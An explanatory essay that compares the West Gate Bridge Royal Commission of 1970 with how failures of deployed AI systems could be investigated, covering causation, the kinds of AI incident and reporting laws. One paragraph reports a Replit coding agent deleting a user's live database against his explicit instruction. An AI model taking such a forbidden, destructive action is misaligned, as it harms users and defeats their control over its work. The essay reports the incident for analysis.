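# The West Gate Bridge Royal Commission as a model for investigating failures of deployed AI systems

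## The bridge, the companies and the Royal Commission

The West Gate Bridge crosses the Yarra River in Melbourne, Australia. On 15 October 1970, during construction, one of its steel spans fell and killed 35 workers. To find out why, the state government of Victoria set up a Royal Commission, a temporary public inquiry with legal power to call witnesses and demand documents. Nine months later the three commissioners reported that the last event before the fall was the removal of some bolts, but that the failure had begun much earlier, chiefly in the work of the bridge's designers in London. Investigators of serious failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have to trace the last thing that went wrong back to the decisions that made it possible, and the West Gate inquiry is one model they could use.

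### The bridge

The plan was for an eight-lane toll bridge 2.6 kilometres long, most of it concrete. The Melbourne barrister Donald Charrett (2009), in *Contractual lessons from construction failures*, counts twelve concrete spans on the east side and nine on the west. Between them were five steel spans with a combined length of 848 metres, according to the forensic engineer Sean Brady in Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. Cables helped to support the middle three. Each span is named after the piers at its ends. Spans 10-11 and 14-15, at the western and eastern ends of the steelwork, were each 112 metres long.

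All five steel spans were box girders. A box girder is a hollow beam of thin steel plates, with ribs called stiffeners fixed to the plates to keep them straight. The top and bottom plates are the flanges, and the side plates are the webs. At West Gate the box was a trapezoid in cross-section, and internal walls divided it into three cells. The hollow shape puts most of the steel near the top and bottom of the beam, where it resists bending best, so a box girder can cross a wide gap without being very heavy.

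The weakness of a box girder is its thin plates. When a span sags between two supports, its bottom flange stretches and its top flange shortens. Thin steel copes well with stretching, but under compression it can buckle, bowing suddenly sideways at a load far below the one that would crush the metal, as a plastic ruler does when someone pushes its ends together. For an ideal slender strut with hinged ends, the buckling load is P = π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length that is free to bow. Because L is squared, doubling the distance between points of restraint cuts the buckling load to a quarter. Much of the design of a box girder therefore involves deciding how strong the stiffeners should be and how far apart to place them, and making sure they hold the plate where the calculations assume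 they do.

Plates and stiffeners reach a site in limited lengths, and bolted joints called splices carry force from one piece to the next. A transverse splice runs across the width of the girder. Each splice is part of the load path, the route by which forces travel through a structure's members to the ground. If someone removes bolts from a splice, the remaining bolts and the neighbouring steel have to carry the force instead. An engineer with the drawings can trace a bridge's load path member by member and calculate the force each part must carry.

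Fabricators give a long girder a slight upward curve, called camber, so that it flattens rather than sags under its own weight and the weight of the road. Camber caused unusual trouble at West Gate because the contractor chose to build each of the two outer steel spans as two half-width girders, raise them separately to a height of about 50 metres, and then join them along the centreline of the bridge. The cambers of the two halves had to match, but on span 10-11 they differed by about 11 centimetres. The site team tried to push the higher half down with concrete blocks as kentledge, or temporary weight.

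The last term is the margin of safety, which is how far a structure's strength exceeds the load it must carry. Engineers often express it as a factor, strength divided by load. A strut that buckles at 150 tonnes and carries 100 has a factor of 1.5. At a factor of 1.0, it has no spare strength to cover a calculation error or an unplanned load. A bridge needs an adequate margin at every stage of construction as well as under traffic, because a girder that is safe when complete can be dangerously weak while still in two halves.

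Box girder bridges were popular when Melbourne ordered the West Gate Bridge. They had spread through Europe after the Second World War, especially in West Germany, where engineers were replacing bridges lost in the war. Between 1969 and 1973 five of them failed, killing 56 people, 35 of them at West Gate. Brady, writing for Engineers Ireland, attributes the failures to the profession's poor understanding of how thin-plate bridges behave.

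### The companies

The client was the Lower Yarra Crossing Authority. Victoria's government did not have the money for a new crossing, so industries in Melbourne's western suburbs formed a non-profit company to raise it, and Parliament gave the Authority powers to finance, build and run a toll bridge. The way the Authority bought its bridge was influenced by the King Street Bridge in Melbourne, which had failed in service in 1962 and whose builders had supplied design and construction as one package. For West Gate, the Authority returned to what Charrett describes as the conventional arrangement. It hired eminent consulting engineers to prepare the design and supervise the work, and let separate contracts for construction.

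Freeman Fox and Partners, a London firm, designed the steel bridge. The firm had designed another box girder bridge, at Milford Haven in Wales, which collapsed during construction on 2 June 1970 and killed four people. Maunsell and Partners were joint consulting engineers with Freeman Fox. The Commission directed its main criticism of the design at Freeman Fox, but John Connal, a bridge designer who joined Maunsell in 1981, told the engineering magazine create that the shadow of the failure lingered over much of his career there.

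The first steel contractor was World Services and Construction (WSC). It started in April 1968 and was due to finish in December 1970. It proposed the half-width method for the outer spans. By early 1970 the company was so far behind that the Authority threatened action under the contract, and the two sides settled. WSC continued to make the steel boxes and put together sub-assemblies. John Holland, an Australian construction company with little experience of large steel bridges, took over erecting the boxes. Its new contract gave it no responsibility for engineering decisions about the stresses in the bridge.

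By the middle of 1970 one company was making the boxes and another was lifting and joining them. The designers were meant to supervise both, and the client was pressing all of them to hurry. The workers had their own quarrels with management, and strikes had interrupted the job from early on.

At 11:50 am on 15 October 1970, span 10-11 gave way while workers were removing bolts from a splice in the top flange to flatten a buckle. About 2,000 tonnes of steel and concrete fell 50 metres to the river bank, killing 35 people and injuring 18. Some of the dead had been at lunch in huts underneath, and others were on or inside the girder, according to Public Record Office Victoria's *Disaster At West Gate*. Caprani (2020), in *Remembering the West Gate Bridge collapse 50 years on*, calls the collapse Australia's worst construction disaster.

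### The Royal Commission

Victoria's Premier, Sir Henry Bolte, announced a Royal Commission the next morning. This is the most formal type of public inquiry in Australia. In an Australian state, the Governor, as the Crown's representative, appoints the commissioners on the advice of the government and gives them terms of reference, the written questions they must answer, which also limit what they may examine. Victoria still uses this procedure. In the Victorian Government's *Victorian Letters Patent* (2026), the Governor, with the advice of the Premier, appoints a single commissioner to inquire into the integrity of major construction projects and sets out the matters for investigation.

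A royal commission is set up for one task and ends when it has reported. The government picks the members, pays for the work and writes the questions. Ministers cannot in practice stop the inquiry once it has begun, so they choose the wording carefully. The commissioners can make recommendations but cannot make law, and governments have put some reports into effect and ignored others almost completely.

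According to *Lessons from failures*, a chapter on West Gate in a book about construction contracts, inquiries into fallen structures usually have to determine the causes and recommend ways of avoiding similar failures. The West Gate commissioners had to report on the causes of the collapse and on whether any aspect of the design was inadequate. The question about design probably mattered a great deal, because commissioners who had only to explain why span 10-11 fell that morning could have written a defensible report about bolts and kentledge. Having to answer it led them to examine the designers' calculations for the bridge, including the parts still standing.

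Mr Justice Barber, a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria, chaired the Commission. The other two members were civil engineers, Professor Frank Bull of the University of Adelaide and Sir Hubert Shirley-Smith, a British bridge builder. Having a majority of engineers was useful because so much of the evidence was technical. Charrett notes that the design contained many errors of arithmetic and engineering principle that nobody had detected before the Commission's inquiry.

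The Commission began on 28 October 1970, thirteen days after the collapse, and finished hearing evidence in May 1971. It heard 52 witnesses, who testified under oath and could be cross-examined, and received 319 exhibits, including letters, legal documents, plans, drawings and photographs. The spoken evidence ran to more than two million words, according to Bill Hitchings, author of *West Gate*.

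Accounts differ on how many days the Commission sat. Hitchings gives 73, as does the Museums Victoria catalogue entry for a copy of the report. Charrett and Public Record Office Victoria give 80, as does Andrew May in an encyclopedia of Melbourne. The two sources for 73 share a phrase about breaking only for Christmas and Easter, so they may not be independent. The figure of 80 seems more reliable because Charrett worked from the Commission's report and the Public Record Office holds official records of the disaster.

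The commissioners submitted their report on 14 July 1971, and the government presented it to Parliament on 3 August, as the West Gate Bridge Royal Commission Act 1970 required. The Government Printer sold the report to the public for $1.90 as a paperback of 144 large pages.

On 4 August the Authority's chairman, Oscar Meyer, denied the report's finding that the Authority had made "quick and ill-considered decisions", the New Zealand Press Association reported. Meyer also said that the Authority would consider trying to recover money from Freeman Fox.

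In October 2026 South Australia appointed Iain Ross, an economist and former judge, to lead a Royal Commission on AI. The South Australian Government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) names the other members as Kate Pounder, who was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia and has worked with OpenAI, and Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford University. With one former judge and two members from technical or industry backgrounds, the panel looks much like the West Gate panel of 1970, but its purpose is different. The West Gate commissioners had to explain a collapse that killed 35 people. South Australia wants proposals on matters such as schools, jobs, public services and regulation, and the government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence* rules out a mainly retrospective inquiry of a judicial or legal kind.

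### The parts of a deployed AI system

To work backwards from an AI failure, investigators need to know what there is to examine. For an assistant that answers a bank's customers, the first part is the training data, a vast collection of text, computer code and often images. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, uses this data to train a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network is good at predicting what comes next in a piece of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer therefore trains it further, for instance on examples of good answers and on ratings of the answers it produces. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use in a product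 or service. It writes standing instructions, which the model receives with each conversation, and it may connect tools, such as a search engine or the system that holds customers' accounts, so that the model can look things up and take actions. The model also receives users' questions and documents, which affect what it does. One company can be responsible for nearly all of these parts, or half a dozen can share them. For example, a bank might rent a model that a second firm has adapted from a third firm's base model, and connect it to tools from a fourth.

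When such an assistant empties the wrong account, the event is an AI incident, one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The cause could lie in any of the parts, or in how two of them fit together. Barber, Bull and Shirley-Smith faced a similar problem. They had to consider a designer, two contractors and a client, and the last action before the collapse, the removal of the bolts, explained very little by itself.

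The West Gate Bridge fell while it was being built, but the defects in its design would have remained once it was in use. The commissioners found that the margins of safety were too low during erection and "would also have been inadequate in the service condition", that is, with the bridge complete and carrying traffic. The unusual method of erection exposed the defects early. The collapse is therefore relevant to failures of deployed AI systems, although on its face it more closely resembles a model failing in its developer's own tests.

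Two further objections concern AI itself. An AI model has no fixed equivalent of the load path that engineers can draw for a bridge, so it is unclear whether anyone could trace a failure through the model as the Commission traced one through the steel. AI systems can also have many more contributors than West Gate had, spread across companies and countries, and a single inquiry may not be able to reach them all. No published work appears to compare the Commission with AI investigations at any length, so the case has to draw on separate writing about the bridge and about AI incidents. The question is which parts of the Commission's method an inquiry into a deployed AI system could use, and whether these two differences rule out the rest.

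## What caused the collapse

The immediate cause of the collapse, meaning the last event that set it off, was the removal of some bolts on span 10-11 on the morning of 15 October 1970. The underlying causes were earlier conditions and decisions that made the collapse possible. They went back more than two years, to WSC's plan for lifting the outer spans and to design work that Freeman Fox did badly in London. The commissioners had to look for both kinds of cause because their terms of reference covered "the cause or causes direct and indirect" (quoted by Sarah Gregson and Elizabeth Humphrys in their chapter of Sheldon, Gregson and colleagues' *The Regulation and Management of Workplace Health and Safety*, 2021).

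### Lifting the spans in halves

WSC jacked up its half-width girders one at a time and slid each sideways into place on the piers. This halved the weight of each lift. According to Charrett, nobody had used the method anywhere in the world under similar conditions. In Balinski's *Fifty years on from the West Gate Bridge collapse* (2020), the retired civil engineer Ken McInnes explains that a contractor could instead have raised full-width sections of the box onto a temporary beam and bolted them together there.

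Building the girder in two halves left each half with a free edge. In a complete box, the top flange runs unbroken from one side to the other, and the webs and internal walls hold it at intervals. In each half, a strip of flange stuck out beyond the nearest wall, and nothing held its outer edge until the crew joined the halves along the centreline. In standard theory, a long, flat plate without stiffeners, hinged along one side and free along the other, buckles at about a ninth of the stress it could take with both sides held. That ratio does not apply directly to the flange at West Gate, which had stiffeners, but the stiffeners had to make up for the missing support.

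### The buckle on the east span

When the crew lifted one half of span 14-15 off the trestles at ground level, the free edge of its top flange buckled by 380 mm. Brady's article for Engineers Ireland attributes the buckling to two faults in the stiffening.

One fault was in the transverse stiffeners, which ran across the flange and were supposed to hold the longitudinal stiffeners in line. They were too flexible, so they bent along with the longitudinal stiffeners. The length L in the buckling formula is the distance between firm supports. If a transverse stiffener halfway between two firm supports gives no restraint, L is double what was intended and the buckling load falls to a quarter, for example from 100 tonnes with supports 3 metres apart to 25 tonnes with supports 6 metres apart. A partial loss of restraint that makes the effective length 1.4 times the intended one halves the load.

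The other fault was in the splices that joined the longitudinal stiffeners every 16 metres. At each splice, a flat plate bridged a 318 mm gap between two lengths of stiffener and was bolted to both. The plate had a smaller cross-section than the stiffeners, so the same force produced a higher stress in it. It also lay to one side of them, so compression passed through it off-centre, bending it as well as squeezing it. For a flat plate of thickness t with a force acting at a distance e from its centre, bending raises the peak stress to (1 + 6e/t) times the direct stress. If nothing else steadies the plate, an offset of only a sixth of its thickness makes the peak stress twice the direct stress.

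Some engineers doubted whether the usual calculations could be trusted for such thin plates. According to the review article *Box Girder Bridges*, nobody can predict or control the exact contours of the plates in a very large box during fabrication and erection, so calculations that treat the surfaces as flat are unreliable. A plate that is already slightly bowed starts to bend further as soon as it is compressed.

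The crew could have lowered the half-girder onto its trestles and straightened the flange on the ground, but the site team went on with the lift. Once the half-girder rested on the piers, 50 metres up, nobody could take the load off it, so workers had to remove the buckle with the steel under stress. They took bolts out of some of the transverse splices in the top flange. The flange plates on either side of the joint could then slide over one another, and the overlap took up the extra length in the bulge. Workers then drilled new holes or widened the old ones and put in new bolts. The span survived, which probably made the method look safer than it was.

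### Concrete blocks on the west span

To prevent the same buckling on span 10-11, the team added another longitudinal stiffener to the free flange and ran diagonal braces from that flange to the bottom of the girder. Both halves went up without buckling, and by 1 September 1970 they were side by side on the piers. But near the middle of the span, the north half was about 115 mm higher than the south half.

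Hydraulic jacks had closed a smaller gap on the east span, but Brady writes that the gap on the west span was too large for them. John Holland proposed the kentledge blocks to save time. Burton (2007), in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the bending moments and stresses that blocks and jacks would have caused on the west span and concluded that jacks would have been preferable.

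Accounts differ on the number of blocks. Gregson and Humphrys give seven, each weighing eight tonnes. Balinski gives ten, as does the trade-union account *West Gate Bridge 50th Anniversary* (OHS Reps, 2020). Brady's total of 51 tonnes is much closer to the weight of seven blocks (56 tonnes) than of ten (80 tonnes). Most likely, ten blocks were on the site from an earlier job and the crew put seven of them on the girder. Either way, John Holland used more than Jack Hindshaw, Freeman Fox's resident engineer, had approved.

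Fifty-one tonnes of blocks would have added at most about 14 meganewton metres (MN m) to the bending moment in a 112-metre span. A bending moment is a force multiplied by a distance, and it measures how strongly loads bend a beam at a given point. A weight P at the middle of a beam of length L, supported at each end, produces a bending moment of PL/4 there. Fifty-one tonnes weigh about 0.5 MN, which gives 0.5 × 112 / 4 = 14 MN m. Blocks spread along the deck, or placed away from the middle, would add less. Ten blocks of eight tons would have added at most about 22 MN m.

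The girder's own weight bent it far more than the blocks did. About 2,000 tonnes fell on 15 October, so the half-girder weighed at most about 1,000 tonnes. An evenly spread weight W produces a moment of WL/8 at mid-span, which for 1,000 tonnes is about 137 MN m. At that weight, the 51 tonnes of concrete blocks increased the bending by about a tenth. If the half-girder weighed only 500 tonnes, the increase was about a fifth. Both increases are well within the 50 per cent that a factor of safety of 1.5 would allow. This rough estimate suggests that the flange had very little strength to spare before the blocks were added. It agrees with the Commission's finding, as Charrett summarises it, that the factor of safety was too low in many of the erection conditions Freeman Fox had approved, even without kentledge or unbolting.

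The blocks brought the two halves into line, but the top flange of the north half buckled near mid-span, beside the splice between the girder sections called box 4 and box 5. On 9 September Hindshaw wrote in a diary, "Obvious overstress due to concrete kentledge." The buckle cannot have happened in mid-May, the date OHS Reps gives, because the lift of the south half did not begin until 17 August. The commissioners treated the buckle as a sign that the structure had already partly failed.

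### The five weeks before the collapse

The span stood for about five weeks with the buckle in it and less than a third of the joint between its halves complete. In September, engineers rechecking the design warned in an interim report that some splices were likely to be overstressed. A stop-work order followed, according to Gregson and Humphrys. David Ward, Freeman Fox's section engineer on the west side, told the Commission that he knew of the order but that work there did not stop.

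On 14 October Ward gave written instructions to straighten the buckle "without further delay". William Tracy, John Holland's section engineer, had insisted on having them in writing because he had doubts about removing the bolts. Ward wanted the buckle out so that workers could finish bolting the flange to a diaphragm, a cross-wall inside the box that helps it keep its shape. The buckle was holding the flange plate away from the diaphragm.

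### The morning of 15 October

According to extracts from the Commission's report in An Engineer's Aspect's *The West Gate Bridge Collapse* (2009), the work began at about 8:30 am. After the crew had loosened about sixteen bolts, the two plates slipped against each other and jammed the loose bolts in their holes. Ernest Enness, a steelwork inspector for Freeman Fox, suggested tightening the jammed bolts with an air gun until they snapped. The shock of each break knocked the pieces out and cleared the hole.

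By the end, the crew had removed about 30 bolts from the box 5 side of the splice and about seven from the box 4 side. This explains why later accounts give two totals, since Charrett's figure of about 30 matches the box 5 side alone and Brady's 37 matches both sides combined.

The engineers could see the bulge shrink from about 90 mm to less than 30 mm, which suggested that the work was succeeding. But in some places the plates had slid so far that the bolt holes no longer lined up at all.

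Meanwhile, the stress in the remaining steel was increasing. In a beam that bends under a moment M, the stress at a given level is σ = My/I, where y is the distance from the neutral axis, the level at which compression changes to tension. I depends on how much steel is in the cross-section and how far it lies from that axis. When bolts are removed from the top flange, part of the flange stops carrying load at the splice, so I falls. The neutral axis also moves down towards the steel that still carries load, which increases y at the top. Both changes raise the stress at the top of the girder, even though the load stays the same.

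If a fifth of a flange stops carrying force and the rest takes over evenly, the average stress in the rest rises by a quarter. If half of it stops, the stress doubles. Removing the later bolts therefore raised the stress more than removing the early ones, and there was no reason to expect a gradual warning. At West Gate the force would not have spread evenly, and much of it would have gone into the steel next to the gap, which was also made of thin plates.

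The failure followed that route. The buckle spread from the panel next to the centreline into the two panels beyond it, and the upper part of the inner web buckled as well. Ward and others felt the north half settle gently. At about 11 am Ward telephoned for Hindshaw. Workers had begun to put bolts back, and the flange had come down far enough for them to connect it to the diaphragm, but they first had to remove a diagonal brace whose damaged ends were in the way.

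Hindshaw came across and at first saw nothing that seemed to be getting worse, but he was worried enough to telephone Gerit Hardenberg, a senior WSC representative, for advice. Hardenberg heard him wonder aloud, "Shall I get the bods off?" Almost immediately, at 11:50, the remaining bolts in the top flange sheared and the north half began to drop. Because the halves were partly joined, its load passed to the south half, which could not carry it, and the whole span fell. Hindshaw and Tracy were among the dead.

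### What the commissioners concluded

The commissioners had no doubt that removing the bolts had triggered the collapse. But they wrote that it would be "entirely misleading" to attribute the failure to this action alone, and that its sources lay "much further back".

The commissioners attributed the collapse primarily to the designer, Freeman Fox, which had "failed altogether to give a proper and careful regard" to structural design and had not properly checked whether the steel contractor WSC's proposals for erecting the bridge were safe. Charrett explains that British consulting engineers of the time normally left the contractor to calculate the stresses during erection. To do that, WSC needed to know how Freeman Fox had designed the bridge. The steel contract required Freeman Fox to hand over its design calculations, but Freeman Fox was not a party to that contract, so WSC could not enforce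 the requirement and never received them. Freeman Fox then approved WSC's erection calculations without checking them. Neither company had made sure the half-girders were strong enough, though each could suppose that the other had.

The secondary cause was WSC's method of erection. The commissioners found that the method needed more than usual care, though they did not hold that it was bound to fail. They also found that neither WSC nor John Holland seemed to have appreciated this need, and that Freeman Fox had not stopped the contractors from using dangerous procedures. In this account, a method with so little margin for error was likely to lead to improvisation such as the kentledge and the unbolting.

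The commissioners also ruled out a "sudden onslaught of natural forces" and a surprising failure of new material, according to a passage of their report quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *Utterly Unnecessary*. They cleared the companies that had supplied the materials.

Freeman Fox had ordered another 160 tons of stiffening steel for West Gate after its Milford Haven bridge fell in June. The commissioners agreed that the steel was needed, but did not accept that it was enough to make the structure safe. Their finding that the safety margins would also have been too low under traffic was harder to verify, because span 10-11 never carried any traffic and the finding rested on calculation. The evidence that the margins were too low during erection was stronger, since two half-girders had buckled before workers removed any bolts on the west side.

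### Testing the distinction

Later writers have not always distinguished immediate causes from underlying ones. Gregson and Humphrys cite an analysis by Coles and Gourley that lists seven "direct" causes of the collapse, including the removal of the bolts but also arithmetic errors in the design and the low factor of safety. If "direct" covers errors made years earlier in London, it no longer separates immediate causes from underlying ones.

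Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether an event was a cause, by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. Span 10-11 had stood for five weeks with the buckle in it, so without the unbolting it would almost certainly not have fallen at 11:50 that morning. The unbolting therefore passes the test, but so do many other events. Without the kentledge there would have been no buckle to remove, and without the difference in camber there would have been no kentledge. Enness told the Commission that he had been against removing the bolts but had not objected at the time. An objection might have stopped the work, so his silence may pass too. The decision to build a bridge across the Yarra also passes. The test is good at eliminating irrelevant events, but it gives no reason to rank one remaining cause above another.

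The result also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. The unbolting was a but-for cause of the fall of span 10-11 on 15 October. It may not have been a but-for cause of the bridge failing at some time in its life, because the commissioners thought the finished bridge would have been unsafe anyway. A similar difficulty arises in law when two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, even though the fires clearly destroyed the house.

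The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a more exact account in "Causes and Conditions" (1965). His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, since there had to be something flammable nearby and no sprinkler to put out the flames. The short circuit and these other conditions were together sufficient for the fire, but they were not necessary, because the house could have burned down in some other way. Without the short circuit, the other conditions would not have been enough. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

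Removing the bolts fits this definition closely. The evidence from West Gate is also better than from most accidents, because the same builders had used the same repair on a similar span.

| | East span (14-15) | West span (10-11) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted as two half-girders | Yes | Yes |
| Buckle in the top flange | 380 mm, at the free edge during the lift | About 90 mm, near mid-span under the blocks |
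| Difference in level closed with | Hydraulic jacks | Concrete blocks |
| Bolts removed at full height | Yes | Yes, about 37 |
| Result | Stood | Fell |

Unbolting a transverse splice was not enough by itself to cause the collapse, because the east span, designed by the same office, survived it. The west span had stood for five weeks under the other conditions, so those were not enough without the unbolting. Box girders could also collapse without this combination of conditions, as one did at Milford Haven, where nobody was removing bolts.

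The comparison between the spans is limited because the west span had extra stiffening and the buckles were of different kinds. The weight of the concrete blocks is the most obvious difference and may explain why a risky repair became fatal, but comparing only two spans cannot prove it. Brady suggests that the size of the buckle also mattered and calls the western one considerably larger, but the measurements indicate that it was smaller.

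The weak design and the kentledge were also INUS conditions, and Mackie's definition, like the but-for test, does not rank such conditions. His idea of the causal field does help. The field is the background that an investigator takes for granted when asking what made the difference. If the background is span 10-11 as it stood early on 15 October, with its thin margins and its buckle, then the bolts made the difference. If the background is large steel bridges in general, most of which do not collapse during construction, then the design and the method of erection made the difference. Whoever writes an inquiry's terms of reference largely chooses the field. The Victorian government chose a wide one by including indirect causes and the adequacy of the design.

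The report also supports a reason for putting the design first that does not depend on the choice of field, though the commissioners did not make this argument themselves. Removing 37 bolts from one splice could contribute to only a few possible disasters, all on span 10-11 and within a few hours. The weak design could contribute to many more, because it could combine with kentledge and unbolting, with some other mishap during erection or, if the commissioners were right about the finished bridge, with ordinary traffic. An underlying cause, in this sense, is one that belongs to many of the sets of conditions sufficient for a failure. Correcting the design would have ruled out all of these combinations, whereas forbidding the unbolting would have ruled out only one.

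### Where to stop

A search for earlier causes has no natural end. The crew removed the bolts because of the buckle. The buckle came from the kentledge, which John Holland used because the cambers did not match. The cambers had to be matched at that height because WSC had built the span in halves, a method Freeman Fox had approved without a proper check. Freeman Fox worked in a profession that left erection stresses to contractors. Burton argues that the profession also did not understand slender plates under compression, and points to the other box girder failures of those years and the dozens of bridges that needed strengthening. Burton also cites research from as late as 2006 on how stiffened plates buckle.

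The commissioners traced the collapse mainly to the companies, while Brady's account traces it further back, to the whole profession's ignorance of plate buckling. Designers are less to blame for not knowing what nobody knew. But that ignorance does not excuse mistakes in arithmetic or the approval of unchecked calculations, which Freeman Fox could have avoided with the knowledge of 1970. The Commission therefore had good reason to trace the causes no further back than the design office, the earliest point at which identifiable people had both the duty and the means to act differently.

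Gregson and Humphrys argue that the Commission paid too little attention to the state's failure to regulate the project. The Country Roads Board, Victoria's highway authority, received the plans for approval, but the inquiry heard little evidence that its staff were ever on the site. Sir Gilbert Roberts, the bridge's designer, told the commissioners that official standards for bridge design were "not necessary" and that a designer must have "his own code of conduct". Regulators had a duty and the means to act, so the inquiry should have examined them closely too. According to OHS Reps, the unions' lawyers had asked for terms of reference that specifically mentioned workers' safety, and the commissioners replied that the existing terms were wide enough. Those terms allowed the inquiry to examine regulation without requiring it to do so.

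Investigators of an AI failure would also have to choose how far back to trace its causes. When the bank's assistant empties the wrong account, the immediate cause is the command that the model sent to the account system, and an inquiry that stopped there could recommend little more than blocking that command. Tracing the failure back to the industry's limited understanding of neural networks would identify a condition common to every such assistant, including those that never emptied an account. The useful findings are likely to lie between the two, such as who let the model move money without confirmation and who was supposed to have tested it first.

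## Which AI failures could have an inquiry of this kind

The West Gate collapse suited a single public inquiry for four reasons. It happened at one place and time, so the commissioners knew which steel to examine and which weeks of letters and diaries mattered most. The victims could be identified, and all of them had been at the site. Nobody disputed that the bridge had failed. And the people who made the important decisions worked for a few companies, so the Commission could question most of those who survived. Some AI failures share all four features, and others have hardly any.

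### One accident or one destructive action

The AI failures most like the bridge collapse are physical accidents. At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a permanent US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The employee whose job was to watch the road was looking at a phone. The investigators then looked beyond the crash itself to Uber's management, which they criticised for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers. The time, place and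 victim were clear from the start, and Uber controlled most of the relevant factors.

An AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, can also cause damage in a moment. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The deletion happened on a server, but a log of commands can show when an event happened as well as a collapsed bridge span can. Lemkin was the obvious victim, and Replit's chief executive publicly accepted that the deletion should not have been possible.

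Lemkin recovered the data, so a royal commission would have been disproportionate. But the harm was small largely because of what the agent had access to. If a hospital used an agent with the same unchecked power to delete records, people could die. The size of the harm is therefore a poor guide to how much investigators could learn from a failure.

### A wrong answer given to many people

In the months before the 2026 US midterm elections, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok) more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

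This failure did not happen at a single place or time. Even the correct answer to a question about how to vote varies, because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains. The victims are also unknown. A wrong answer can send a voter to the wrong polling place, one of the risks in States United's *AI and Elections*. But Forum AI could count only bad answers, not lost votes, because some people who received wrong answers would have checked them elsewhere, and others would never have learned why they missed a deadline.

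People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. When Forum AI judged the election answers on bias and choice of sources as well as accuracy, the failure rate rose to 90%. A developer could accept that one answer gave a wrong date but deny that another was biased.

There is also no reason to expect these errors to have a single cause. One chatbot might have learned an old rule in training, another might have used a search tool that returned a page from the previous election, and a third might have had a safeguard that did not run. An inquiry into these errors would amount to several inquiries, one for each product or even each type of error.

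Whether a recurring failure is one incident or many is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 people the same expired registration deadline. There are 50,000 incidents if we count answers, one if we count causes, and perhaps a few hundred, or none, if we count people who failed to register as a result. Anyone paying compensation needs the number of people harmed, but an investigator looking for the cause would do better to treat all 50,000 answers as one incident, because one explanation covers them all.

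Australia has already held a royal commission into an automated error of this repetitive kind. The federal government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then nothing while on unemployment benefit in the second half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

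Robodebt harmed a great many people at different places and times, yet the commission that reported on it in July 2023 could trace what had happened. The wrong debts came from one method, and officials and ministers had left records of how they adopted and defended it. An inquiry can therefore investigate scattered harms if they share a cause, because investigators then know where to look. The wrong answers about elections might share a cause within one chatbot, but probably not across all four.

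### Harm that shows only in statistics

Some harm can't be seen in any single case. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 adults go to hospital each year with a certain illness, and using a chatbot raises the figure to 11. Among a million users, the expected number of patients rises from 100 to 110. Chance alone makes a yearly count of about 100 vary by roughly its square root, or 10, so nobody would notice the increase. Among ten million users, the expected number rises from 1,000 to 1,100, while chance variation is only about 32. Researchers could then detect the harm, but they would need a good comparison group, because people who use a chatbot may differ from other people in ways that affect their health.

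Even then, nobody could say which 100 of the 1,100 patients would otherwise have stayed well. If all the patients are alike in other respects, the probability that the chatbot made the difference for any one of them is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A person suing for damages usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With only statistics like these as evidence, a patient could show this only if the chatbot had more than doubled the rate of illness.

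The West Gate commissioners could start with a fallen span and work backwards. When an AI system is suspected of harming people's health and there is no single event to reconstruct, statisticians with access to usage and health records would have to do the early work. Once they had established a link between the system and the harm, a public inquiry could question particular people and examine documents to find out what the company knew about the danger and when.

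### What companies must report

People across Melbourne soon knew that the West Gate Bridge had fallen, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its system has failed. The European Union, California and New York now require companies to report certain events.

| | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
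| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Began on 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report these incidents, set out in Article 73, covers only high-risk systems, which include AI in products covered by EU safety law and AI for sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and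 access to essential services among these uses.

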